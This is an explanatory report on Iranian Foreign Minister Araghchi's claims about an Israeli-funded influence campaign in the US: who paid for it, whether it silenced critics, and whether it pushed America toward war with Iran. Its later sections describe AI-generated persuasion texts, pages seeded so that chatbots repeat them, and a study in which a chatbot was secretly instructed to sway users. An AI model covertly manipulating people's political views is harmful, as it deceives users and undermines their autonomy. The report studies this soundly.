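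If Qatar had signed the contract, it would be fair to say that it was paying to change American opinion. Saying that it silences any American critic would require evidence of silenced critics, and Araghchi gave none for Israel. The objection is therefore stronger against his claim about silencing critics than against his complaint about the campaign. His wartime reference to a "small cabal" of Israel's supporters was more troubling because it targeted a supposedly secretive group of Americans rather than a foreign government. But even if he is prejudiced, calling him an antisemite does not answer questions about the payments.

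### The White House and other governments

Neither the White House nor Israel had replied to Araghchi when Shrivastav reported the post, but that means little because it was not yet 8:30 a.m. in Washington. No later reply from either government is known. Netanyahu's ABC interview was about Vance's accusation, which by then mattered far more to Israel than an Iranian minister's.

The nearest White House statement came the day before the post. Karoline Leavitt, the press secretary, had to explain why Vance was defending talks with Iran when Trump had recently called the Iranians liars and said dealing with them was a waste of time. She said the two men had spoken at different points in the war and were "on the exact same page", according to Reuters, which reported no comment from her on Israel's campaign.

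News reports about the post do not mention a response from any Gulf, European, Russian, Chinese, Turkish or Pakistani official, though one may have commented at a routine briefing that received little attention. The Russian and Turkish state news agencies reported the post, but their coverage does not show what either government thought of it.

The same caution applies to *Israel Uses AI-Generated Messages in US Influence Campaign* (2026), an entry in a database of incidents involving AI kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The entry describes the text messages as a campaign using fake identities. An AI system wrote the summary, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the database as its own view or its members'.

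## Whether American taxpayers paid for the campaign

Araghchi wrote that Israel "is using US taxpayer dollars" to silence critics, but he did not explain how American money would have funded the campaign. He could have meant that Israel spent American aid on it directly, or that the aid buys weapons Israel would otherwise have to buy with its own money, leaving it more to spend on publicity. No public record supports the first reading, and American law largely rules it out. The second is sounder, but it applies to everything the Israeli government buys, and Israel would probably have paid for the campaign without any aid.

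### Where the payments started

The filings trace the money from Parscale's subcontractors back through his firm Clock Tower X and then Havas to the Israeli government, but they don't show where the government got it. The Justice Department's index of Clock Tower X's filings lists the client as "State of Israel via Havas Media Germany GmbH". In its June contract update, Clock Tower X described its work as supporting "Havas' engagement by the State of Israel", and the attached schedule labels every monthly instalment "Digital Advertising".

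Piro, another of Israel's American contractors, filed a registration to work for Havas on behalf of LaPam, the Israeli government's advertising agency, The Jerusalem Post reported. LaPam may also have hired Havas for Parscale's campaign. Axios reported that Parscale was working with the Foreign Ministry, but both could be true if LaPam buys advertising for ministries.

Some of the money may have come from an American firm rather than from taxpayers. Sludge reported that Parscale's firm provided matching funds for Israel's first $6 million.

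Within Israel, the most likely source of the campaign's funding is the budget for hasbara, the country's public diplomacy. The finance and foreign ministers approved 2.35 billion shekels (about $730 million) for 2026, to be spent partly on campaigns and influencers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Smotrich, Sa'ar approve NIS 2.35 billion in hasbara budget*. The New Arab's *Israel to quadruple hasbara spend in bid to salvage international reputation* (2025) compares this with 545 million shekels ($150 million) in 2025. The budget therefore grew 4.3-fold in shekels and, because the shekel had gained value, almost fivefold in dollars.

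Spending may have grown less than the usual comparison implies. The Times of Israel's *Massive public diplomacy budget boost approved for Foreign Ministry* describes the 545 million shekels as an increase in the ministry's funding, so the comparison may set one year's increase against another year's total. But spending has clearly risen sharply. The Jerusalem Post reported that even the 2025 sum was about 20 times what Israel spent before the Gaza war.

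### What American aid can buy

Almost all American aid to Israel is now military. In a ten-year agreement that runs to September 2028, Washington promised $38 billion, or about $3.8 billion a year, if Congress approved the money. Each year, $3.3 billion comes through Foreign Military Financing (FMF), a grant programme for buying weapons, and $500 million comes from the Pentagon's budget for missile defence. These figures are from the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Foreign Aid to Israel* (2025). Economic grants to Israel, which would have been a more natural source of money for publicity, ended in the 2008 fiscal year.

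Congress adds to its regular aid to Israel in wartime. Semler points out in *How much aid has the US given Israel?* that total aid reached $12.5 billion in the 2024 fiscal year, including $5.7 billion for missile and laser defence that some counts leave out. For 2026 Congress added $202 million for joint defence projects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Possible Changes in U.S. Military Aid to Israel* (2026).

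Israel cannot spend an FMF grant as it likes. Congress appropriates the money each year, and the government transfers it to an interest-bearing account in Israel's name at the US Federal Reserve. The State Department oversees the programme. Israel chooses what to buy, American officials approve the purchase, and most of the money goes to American arms companies. *Title 22* of the U.S. Code allows the president to use the programme to finance "defense articles, defense services, and design and construction services", which do not include websites, influencers or text messages about Gaza.

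Israel buys many of its American weapons through the US government. But it spends about a third of the grant on contracts it negotiates directly with American companies, and a publicity contract would be easiest to hide among those. The Pentagon's arms-sales agency, the Defense Security Cooperation Agency, has to approve each one. Its *Guidelines for Foreign Military Financing of Direct Commercial Contracts* (2009), which it replaced in March 2017, required the main contractor to be an American supplier able to do much of the work itself. They also required a special justification for using brokers or other intermediaries. A German advertising company that passed most of the work to others would have failed to meet either requirement.

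Under the guidelines, a foreign government could also lose its funding for a contract if it had asked the arms company for free advertising as a condition of the award. So Israel could not legitimately have bought missiles with American money and had the manufacturer pay for its publicity in return.

Israel could have broken the rules and used US aid to pay for the $46.5 million contract, but it would have had to deceive the Pentagon and risk losing $3.3 billion a year. Its hasbara budget could cover the contract nearly 16 times over.

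Some of the grant is harder to trace because Israel may spend it at home, on weapons from Israeli companies. The amount allowed was $450.3 million in the 2025 fiscal year and falls to zero by 2028. Israel must still spend this money on arms, and the ten-year agreement calls for it to give Washington detailed information about how it uses the money.

The other is the interest on the Federal Reserve account. Israel used it partly to repay its debts to the US government, which it finished paying off in June 2023. Israel is not allowed to buy arms in Israel with the interest, but the Congressional Research Service does not say what it has bought since. At 4% a year, for example, $1 billion left in the account for 12 months would earn $40 million, nearly the price of Parscale's contract. Nobody has produced evidence that Israel spent any of the interest on publicity.

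### Did the aid free up money for publicity?

Suppose a mother pays her son's rent and he buys a motorbike. She did not pay for the motorbike directly, but he might not have been able to afford it without her. Economists call money fungible when a gift for one purpose lets the receiver spend more on another. Whether she helped to buy the motorbike depends on what he would have done without her money. If he would have moved somewhere cheaper and still bought the motorbike, her money only got him a better flat. If he would have paid the rent himself, bought the motorbike and gone without a holiday, her money in effect paid for the holiday.

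American aid funded Parscale's campaign in this sense only if Israel would have bought the same weapons with its own money had the aid stopped, and spent less on publicity as a result.

Israel would probably have bought most of the weapons without the aid. According to the Congressional Research Service, if Congress stopped the grants, Israel could pay for its existing orders from its own budget, find other financing or cancel some of them. The aid pays for extra weapons, rather than freeing Israel's own money, only when Israel would otherwise have cancelled the order. Israel can afford to spend a good deal on weapons. Its defence budget has reportedly grown by more than 150% in a decade, and Netanyahu wants to phase out the aid because Israel has "come of age". The FMF grant equals about 7% of the 144 billion shekels that Israel budgeted for defence in 2026.

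But Israel does not buy everything it is offered. It dropped a planned purchase of American V-22 Osprey aircraft, citing its budget. Without grants that it must spend mostly in the United States, it might also choose cheaper weapons or make more of its own.

Israel would have been much less likely to cut publicity. The 2026 budget is a fair test, because money was short. Defence spending jumped while education, health and welfare were cut, according to Ynet's *More money for defense, less for education and health*. The Israel Democracy Institute, a research centre in Jerusalem, warned that the deficit was still high and that government debt would probably keep rising. Yet the government greatly increased the hasbara budget. Foreign Minister Gideon Sa'ar had called such work "another front in the battle Israel is waging to ensure its survival", and a government with that belief will look for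 savings elsewhere.

So if the aid had stopped, Israel would more likely have borrowed more or cut civilian services more deeply. In that case, the money that American taxpayers freed up went to Israeli schools and hospitals or kept down the debt, and little of it went to Parscale.

The history of the two budgets also suggests that aid was not the deciding factor in hasbara spending. In 2023 Israel received $3.8 billion from Washington and, according to The Jerusalem Post's comparison, spent about $7.5 million on hasbara. By 2026 regular aid was still about $3.8 billion, but the hasbara budget was nearly 100 times as large. Extra wartime aid is a more plausible explanation, since Congress approved $8.7 billion in April 2024 and the hasbara budget first rose sharply in 2025. But the war in Gaza could explain both increases, because it created a need for weapons and damaged Israel's reputation.

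### How large the contract is beside the aid

The table compares Parscale's $46.5 million contract with other relevant sums. The percentages are approximate because the contract spans two budget years.

| Sum | Size | Contract as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Regular US aid for one year | $3.8 billion | 1.2% |
| US aid in fiscal 2024, with wartime supplements | $12.5 billion | 0.4% |
| Israel's hasbara budget, 2026 | about $730 million | 6.4% |
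| Israel's state budget, 2026 | $221.6 billion | 0.02% |

The 1.2% in the top row shows only that Parscale's contract is small compared with American aid, not that 1.2% of the aid went to him. The contract also equals 0.3% of the $14.8 billion of arms that Israel exported in 2024, but that doesn't mean foreign arms buyers paid for the text messages. To find the source of the payment, someone would have to trace the money or work out what Israel would have done without the aid.

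The answer depends on what Israel would have done without American aid. The aid made the whole $46.5 million campaign possible if Israel would otherwise have dropped it, and contributed nothing if Israel would have run the same campaign anyway. A middle estimate treats the aid as spread evenly across all government spending. Regular aid equals about 1.7% of the state budget, so American taxpayers would have covered about $800,000 of the contract. Even that may be too high, since hasbara funding fared well in a year of budget cuts and Israel might have paid for the campaign without the aid.

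### Is "US taxpayer dollars" a fair description?

Araghchi's defenders could say that he was describing the relationship as a whole. Washington gives Israel billions of dollars a year, and Israel spends millions persuading Americans to support it, which may be partly an effort to keep the aid coming, as Thomas Massie alleged. An American who dislikes the campaign can reasonably object to subsidising the government behind it, whether or not US aid paid for the campaign itself. A 2025 New York Times/Siena poll found a majority against sending Israel more aid, Axios reported.

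American critics of the aid also judge it by its effect rather than its official purpose. In *The Disappearing Aid Check*, a Quincy Institute paper, Simon (2026) argues that the share of the grant Israel could spend at home was in practice "an industrial subsidy built into what looked like a foreign aid grant". This money gave Israeli arms companies a steady income that did not depend on exports or on Israel's own budget.

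Simon's argument is stronger than Araghchi's because the amount and purpose of the spending it concerns are known. The agreement allowed Israel to buy from its own arms industry, and it did. Araghchi would also have to link weapons spending to publicity, and he offered nothing to support this.

Most readers would take Araghchi's phrase "is using US taxpayer dollars" to mean that their taxes paid for the campaign. If the phrase is justified because US aid frees up Israel's own money for other spending, then American taxpayers also pay for Israel's hospitals, judges and parks.

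Critics could use the same reasoning against Iran. If Tehran spent the frozen assets covered by the June memorandum on food and medicine, it would have more money left for missiles, and they could say that Washington had paid for the missiles.

American aid makes it easier for Israel to afford campaigns like Parscale's, but that is a much weaker claim than Araghchi's.

### Records that could settle the direct claim

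The best evidence would be Israel's own accounts. LaPam or the Foreign Ministry should have a contract with Havas and a record of which budget line funded it. If the money came from the hasbara budget, as seems likely, the claim that American taxpayers paid for the campaign directly is false.

American records could be used to check whether taxpayers paid for the campaign. The Pentagon's arms-sales agency should have a record of every contract with a private company that it has approved for FMF money, and the statements for Israel's Federal Reserve account should show where the interest went. Reports to Congress would be less useful because the law requires the government to notify Congress of some purchases only when they exceed $100 million, more than twice the value of Parscale's contract.

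More FARA filings would probably not show whether American taxpayers paid for the campaign. Agents must disclose how much they received and from whom, but not how the foreign government raised the money. Clock Tower X has already disclosed that its money came from Havas. Filings can also be vague about where money goes. Responsible Statecraft found that Targeted Communications, a firm with a different Israeli contract, had paid $750,000 to a consulting firm it did not name.

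American support for Israel may become harder to trace after 2028. Simon expects Israel to seek joint weapons programmes and Pentagon contracts in place of the grants. This would spread the money across many parts of the defence budget. Congress would no longer vote each year on one visible sum, and its foreign affairs committees could lose much of their oversight.

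## Whether the campaign silenced critics or pushed Washington towards war

Araghchi's other two claims were that Israel was silencing American critics and drawing the United States into a war. Both could be true whoever paid for Israel's campaign. Clock Tower X did attack opponents of the war, but no American is known to have fallen silent as a result. Netanyahu did a great deal to bring about the February attack on Iran, but he did it by lobbying Trump directly. If paid posts mattered, it was probably in the later argument over the June memorandum.

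### What "silence" could mean

A government can silence critics by getting their words taken down, or by punishing them until they or others stop speaking. People also use "silence" more loosely to mean attacking critics or drowning them out. Araghchi did not say which he meant.

Parscale's firm came closest to removing speech in a dispute over Wikipedia. On 2 January its website Justorium published an article claiming that Wikipedia's coverage of Israel and Gaza showed "signs of coordinated bias and manipulation". Poulson describes this as part of an attempt to force changes to Wikipedia's article on genocide in Gaza. But anyone is free to criticise Wikipedia, and Justorium had no power over its volunteer editors. The firm is not known to have got any American's article, post or account removed.

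There is much better evidence that the campaign attacked critics. On 9 March, nine days after the first strikes, Clock Tower X filed Cognitura's *Behind the "Spontaneous" Protests* (2026) with the Justice Department. The article names CODEPINK, the ANSWER Coalition, and the Party for Socialism and Liberation as organisers of the anti-war demonstrations that began in American cities within hours of the bombing. It links the three groups to Neville Roy Singham, an American technology entrepreneur who lives in Shanghai, and concludes that scrutiny of "the foreign networks shaping public discourse" should continue. The label at the foot of the page names the State of Israel, which was paying for the material.

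Scrutiny can lead to punishment. The article mentions that members of the House had asked the Treasury to consider sanctions against Singham and organisations connected to him, and that a congressional committee had demanded documents from another group, The People's Forum. If officials penalised protesters because Israel had paid for a campaign against them, Araghchi could fairly say that critics were being silenced. But the request to the Treasury dates from September 2025 and the committee's investigation also began before the war, so the article added to existing pressure. The article also acknowledges that not every protester knew about the wider network.

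Two other websites, Fact Signal and Feeding You Fiction, exist mainly to rebut critics of Israel, the first with sourced articles and the second with punchy videos. Rebuttals do not stop critics from responding.

The campaign did not drown out its opponents either, at least on its own channels. When Poulson checked in early 2026, the most popular video from Allies for Peace had about 8,900 views, and the one on Allyvia's homepage had 364. These figures leave out the adverts, text messages and influencers, which probably reached far more people. But critics were also vocal in the war's first days, when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) counted more than a dozen conservative influencers who criticised the war at least some of the time, although only a few were firmly opposed. New Lines Magazine quoted two critics with the kind of audience that Israel was paying Parscale to keep: Matt Walsh of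 the pro-Trump Daily Wire, who wrote that a single American death for the freedom of Iranians would be "a travesty", and the pro-Trump pollster Rich Baris, who rejected regime change.

Self-censorship is harder to rule out, because a commentator who decides not to post leaves no record of that decision. Events in Kentucky in 2026 could have given people a reason to keep quiet about Israel.

### Thomas Massie's primary

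Massie lost the Republican primary for his House seat on 19 May, two months before Araghchi's post. With 99% of the votes counted, Ed Gallrein, a former Navy SEAL endorsed by Trump, had 54.9% (57,822 votes) to Massie's 45.1% (47,539), according to Heartland Signal's *Thomas Massie ousted by Trump-backed challenger Ed Gallrein in Kentucky primary* (2026). It was the most expensive House primary in American history, at more than $32 million.

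The Intercept's *Thomas Massie Loses His Seat in a Win for Trump* (2026) reports that AIPAC's super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections) and two other groups with pro-Israel donors spent more than $15.8 million against Massie or for Gallrein. The Washington Examiner's *Trump-backed Ed Gallrein defeats Thomas Massie in Kentucky* (2026) reports $9 million from pro-Israel organisations and more than $7 million from groups aligned with Trump. The two articles probably describe much the same money but seem to classify the super PAC MAGA Kentucky differently. Trump's allies created it to remove Massie, and donors known for supporting Israel helped fund it.

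The known donors were Americans. The billionaire Paul Singer gave MAGA Kentucky $1 million and AIPAC's super PACs another $2.5 million, and a group linked to Miriam Adelson gave MAGA Kentucky $750,000, according to The Signal's *Massie loses primary to Trump-backed Gallrein* (2026). Jeff Yass, also a billionaire, gave $1 million to a group supporting Massie. American law bars foreign governments from spending on elections, and no Israeli government money is known to have gone into the race. Massie blurred the distinction between American donors and the Israeli government when he called the race "a referendum on whether Israel gets to buy seats in Congress".

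Nobody has connected Parscale's firm with the primary, or with the online campaign that Massie complained of in July.

AIPAC set out to punish a critic, and said afterwards that its supporters were proud to "help ensure Massie's defeat". But campaigning against a politician one disagrees with is normal in an election, and it is not clear that the money decided this one. The Intercept wrote that Trump's hatred of Massie may have mattered more to Republican voters, and OPB's *Takeaways from Tuesday's primaries* (2026) treated the result mainly as proof of Trump's power over the party.

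Losing did not silence Massie either. He keeps his seat until January 2027, and two months after his defeat he was accusing Israel of paying influencers. The best argument for Araghchi's word "silence" is that other members of Congress may have concluded from Massie's defeat that criticising Israel could lose them their seats. But that argument is about American donors, and Araghchi was writing about a campaign by the Israeli government.

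### Israel's part in the February decision

The New York Times has published two detailed accounts of how Trump decided to attack Iran, both based largely on anonymous sources. The first, *How Trump decided to go to war* (Mazzetti, Barnes and colleagues, 2 March 2026), describes months of pressure from Netanyahu. In December he asked Trump to approve Israeli strikes on Iran's missile sites. But Trump was considering an attack for his own reasons. In mid-January he threatened to strike Iran in support of protesters there, and Netanyahu asked him to wait because Israel's defences were not ready.

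The second account, republished as The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026), describes how Netanyahu made his main pitch in the White House Situation Room on 11 February. With the head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, on a screen behind him, he presented victory as almost certain. His team said that a joint attack could destroy Iran's missile programme within weeks, and that Iran would be too weak to close the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow waterway through which Gulf oil reaches the world. They said Iranians might then overthrow their government. Trump replied, "Sounds good to me."

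This is the best evidence for Araghchi's word "bamboozle", because parts of the forecast were badly wrong. Iran's government survived and the strait closed. Axios' *MAGA hawk mutiny deepens Trump's isolation on Iran* (2026) reports that the White House, defending the June memorandum, listed reopening the strait among its benefits.

But American intelligence analysts checked Netanyahu's presentation overnight, and the next day the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, called its regime-change scenarios "farcical". General Dan Caine, the president's top military adviser, said that the Israelis routinely "oversell". Caine also warned about the strait, but Trump dismissed the risk because he expected Iran to give in first. Trump said regime change would be "their problem". He remained interested in killing Iran's leaders and crippling its armed forces, which his own officials thought achievable. He chose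 to go to war after his advisers had pointed out the exaggerations in the Israeli case.

Israel also influenced the decision by being ready to attack. "We knew that there was going to be an Israeli action," Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters on 2 March. He said the administration expected Iran to respond by hitting American forces, and had struck first to reduce casualties. Axios' *Rubio's war remarks blow open MAGA elites' Israel split* (2026) reported that no Trump official had so explicitly acknowledged Israel as a driving force behind the war. Araghchi replied that Rubio had "admitted what we all knew", The Jerusalem Post reported.

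The administration retreated the next day. Rubio instead said that Trump had "determined we were not going to get hit first", according to Scripps News' *Rubio walks back claim*. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Leavitt, the press secretary, denied that Rubio had blamed Israel for dragging Trump into the war. Trump also made his remark about forcing Israel's hand.

Rubio had given his first explanation in private before the war, so it is hard to dismiss as a slip. Mazzetti and colleagues report that on 24 February he told congressional leaders that Israel was determined to act and that Iran would hit American bases whoever struck first. Trump had also told Tucker Carlson that he had no choice but to join an Israeli strike.

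This reasoning is weak because it assumes Washington could not prevent Israel's attack. Netanyahu had asked for Trump's approval in December and consulted him about timing in January, so Trump could probably have stopped him, as Carlson urged, but apparently didn't want to. The second New York Times account stresses how closely Trump's views on Iran matched Netanyahu's, and Vance, who had opposed the war, later told Joe Rogan that the United States would have fought even without Israeli influence.

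Neither account mentions Parscale, influencers or paid messages, and it is hard to see where they would have fitted in. The planning group was so small that it excluded the treasury secretary, the energy secretary and the director of national intelligence. Trump made little effort to win public support beforehand, so he had little use for a campaign to create it. Carlson, the broadcaster with the best access to him, visited the Oval Office three times in a month to argue against an attack. At the final meeting on 26 February, the White House communications director, Steven Cheung, reminded Trump that people had not voted for conflict overseas.

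The network's coordinated articles about the war appeared after the first strikes, so they defended a decision Trump had already made. Parscale's websites had portrayed Iran as a threat since autumn 2025, but nobody has shown that this influenced Trump or his advisers.

One senior American alleged something close to Araghchi's version. Joe Kent, the counterterrorism chief who resigned on 17 March, blamed the war on "pressure from Israel and its powerful American lobby", according to AP's *Joe Kent, top counterterrorism official, says Iran posed no imminent threat* (2026). He told Trump that "high-ranking Israeli officials and influential members of the American media" had deceived him with a "misinformation campaign". Jewish Insider's *Joe Kent resigns from top counterterrorism post* (2026) treated these claims as conspiracy theories. Kent's view that Iran posed no imminent threat is worth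 taking seriously because his job gave him access to intelligence about the country. He may have known less about how Trump decided, since his superior, the director of national intelligence, was not at the final meeting.

### The posts against the June memorandum

Paid messages were more likely to have an effect in June, because the ceasefire was fragile and already public, and Trump needed his supporters to accept it. The main evidence that anyone used them is a set of nearly identical posts that the official in TIME's report noticed.

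Many people attacked the deal without being asked to. Axios reported on the day of the agreement that Republican hawks were in open revolt against it. They had wanted a harder line on Iran for years, so a wave of hostile posts was predictable.

Shared opinions explain why many people objected, but not why they used the same words. A longer match is stronger evidence, because two commentators can easily both call a deal a surrender but are unlikely to write the same 20-word sentence independently. The number of posts the official read also matters, because anyone who looks through thousands of posts about one event will find some that resemble each other.

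If the posts were nearly identical, some coordination is more likely than coincidence, but the wording could have come from a source other than Parscale's network.

Their effect is even less certain. The intelligence official cited by TIME described an attempt to change the president's view but did not say it succeeded. The ceasefire also had more obvious problems, including the fighting in Lebanon and Iran's hardliners.

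### American opinion of Israel

Polls do not show that the campaign was changing minds on a large scale. The Pew Research Center asks separately about Israel, its government and its people, and Americans' opinions of all three got worse. *Negative views of Israel, Netanyahu continue to rise among Americans* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports opinions of Israel from a survey of 3,507 adults in late March. *Americans’ views of Israelis have grown increasingly negative* (Alper and Silver, 2026) reports opinions of its government and people from a survey of 12,574 adults in May.

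| Unfavourable opinion of | 2022 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 42% | 53% | 60% |
| The Israeli government | 43% | 59% | 62% |
| The Israeli people | 25% | 38% | 42% |

News reports sometimes confuse these figures. In an article about the campaign, *Israel spends millions to influence US opinion, WSJ reports*, The Jerusalem Post wrote that 69% of Americans had an unfavourable opinion of the Israeli government, but that is Pew's figure for the Palestinian Authority.

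The campaign was doing no better with its target audience. The share of Republicans under 50 with an unfavourable opinion of Israel rose from 50% to 57% in a year. Only 28% of Republicans under 30 viewed the Israeli government favourably, compared with 75% of those aged 65 and over.

Unfavourable views of the Israeli government rose more slowly once Parscale's firm started work. They rose eight points between 2024 and 2025, and three more by the following year. However, the second interval was shorter, and a ceasefire in Gaza began during it. National polls cannot separate the campaign's effect from the effects of two wars.

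### Two experiments on persuasion by AI

Experiments can separate cause from coincidence, and two from 2026 tested methods that resemble parts of the campaign. The first, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), involved 3,160 people. For eight weeks, some used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their opinion of universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up. Others had one conversation with a chatbot that argued openly.

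Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people's answers vary), about as small as the effect of a campaign advert on a candidate's popularity. It was barely distinguishable from zero and did not clearly grow with time. The gap is smaller on another measure in the paper, by which the conversation moved attitudes about ten times as much as the eight weeks did.

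The second study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), found that AI can be very persuasive when people engage with it. Its four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, compared AI systems with ordinary people, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world-championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the human experts could choose their subjects, prepare in advance and win £1,000 bonuses. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

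The researchers traced the advantage to how much information AI could deliver quickly. When they limited an AI system to human speed and human-length messages, coached experts could match it.

That matters for the Friends for Peace texts, which were short conversations with AI. A text message has little room for the large amount of information that made AI so persuasive in the experiments. The recipients also had not volunteered, and could easily ignore a stranger's message about Israel. Still, an exchange like the three-day one with Jessica in Alabama is closer to the conversations that persuaded people than to a passing remark from a chatbot.

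The first experiment is more relevant to GPT framing. Velez and colleagues controlled what their chatbot argued and still moved opinion by only about a point, whereas Parscale's team could only publish pages and hope chatbots would find them. But someone who asks a chatbot directly about American support for Israel might read a whole answer based on one of those pages, and that could affect them more than scattered remarks about basic income.

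Neither study tested influencers. People choose whom to follow, see the same person's posts for months, and may trust a familiar host more than a chatbot. Influencers could also affect policy without persuading their followers. If enough of them attacked a deal on the same day, the president's advisers might conclude that his supporters had turned against it.

### Records and tests that could settle the claims

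To prove that Israel silenced them, critics would have to show something they lost. Social media companies keep records of requests to remove posts, which would show whether Clock Tower X or the Israeli government had asked them to take down Americans' criticism. Messages from the private group chats could show whether the network told influencers to target particular people. Researchers could look for self-censorship by asking commentators and congressional staff, anonymously, whether they had avoided the subject and whom they feared.

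The most useful records for understanding the February decision would be the notes of the Situation Room meetings, the Israeli presentation and the American assessment of it. The public generally cannot request a president's records until five years after he leaves office, and classified ones can stay secret for longer. The narrower question of whether anyone in Parscale's network was paid to call for an attack before 28 February could be answered much sooner from his payment records.

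The June posts would be easier to check. Investigators could look in the group chats, sort the posts by publication time, and compare their wording with that of posts by hawks who had no connection to Parscale. If those hawks used the same phrases first, his network probably did not write them.

SparkFire could measure the effect of the text messages by not sending them to a random sample of the phone numbers on its list and having an independent pollster survey both groups a month later. The pollster would need to include people who never replied to the texts, because they are probably the majority.
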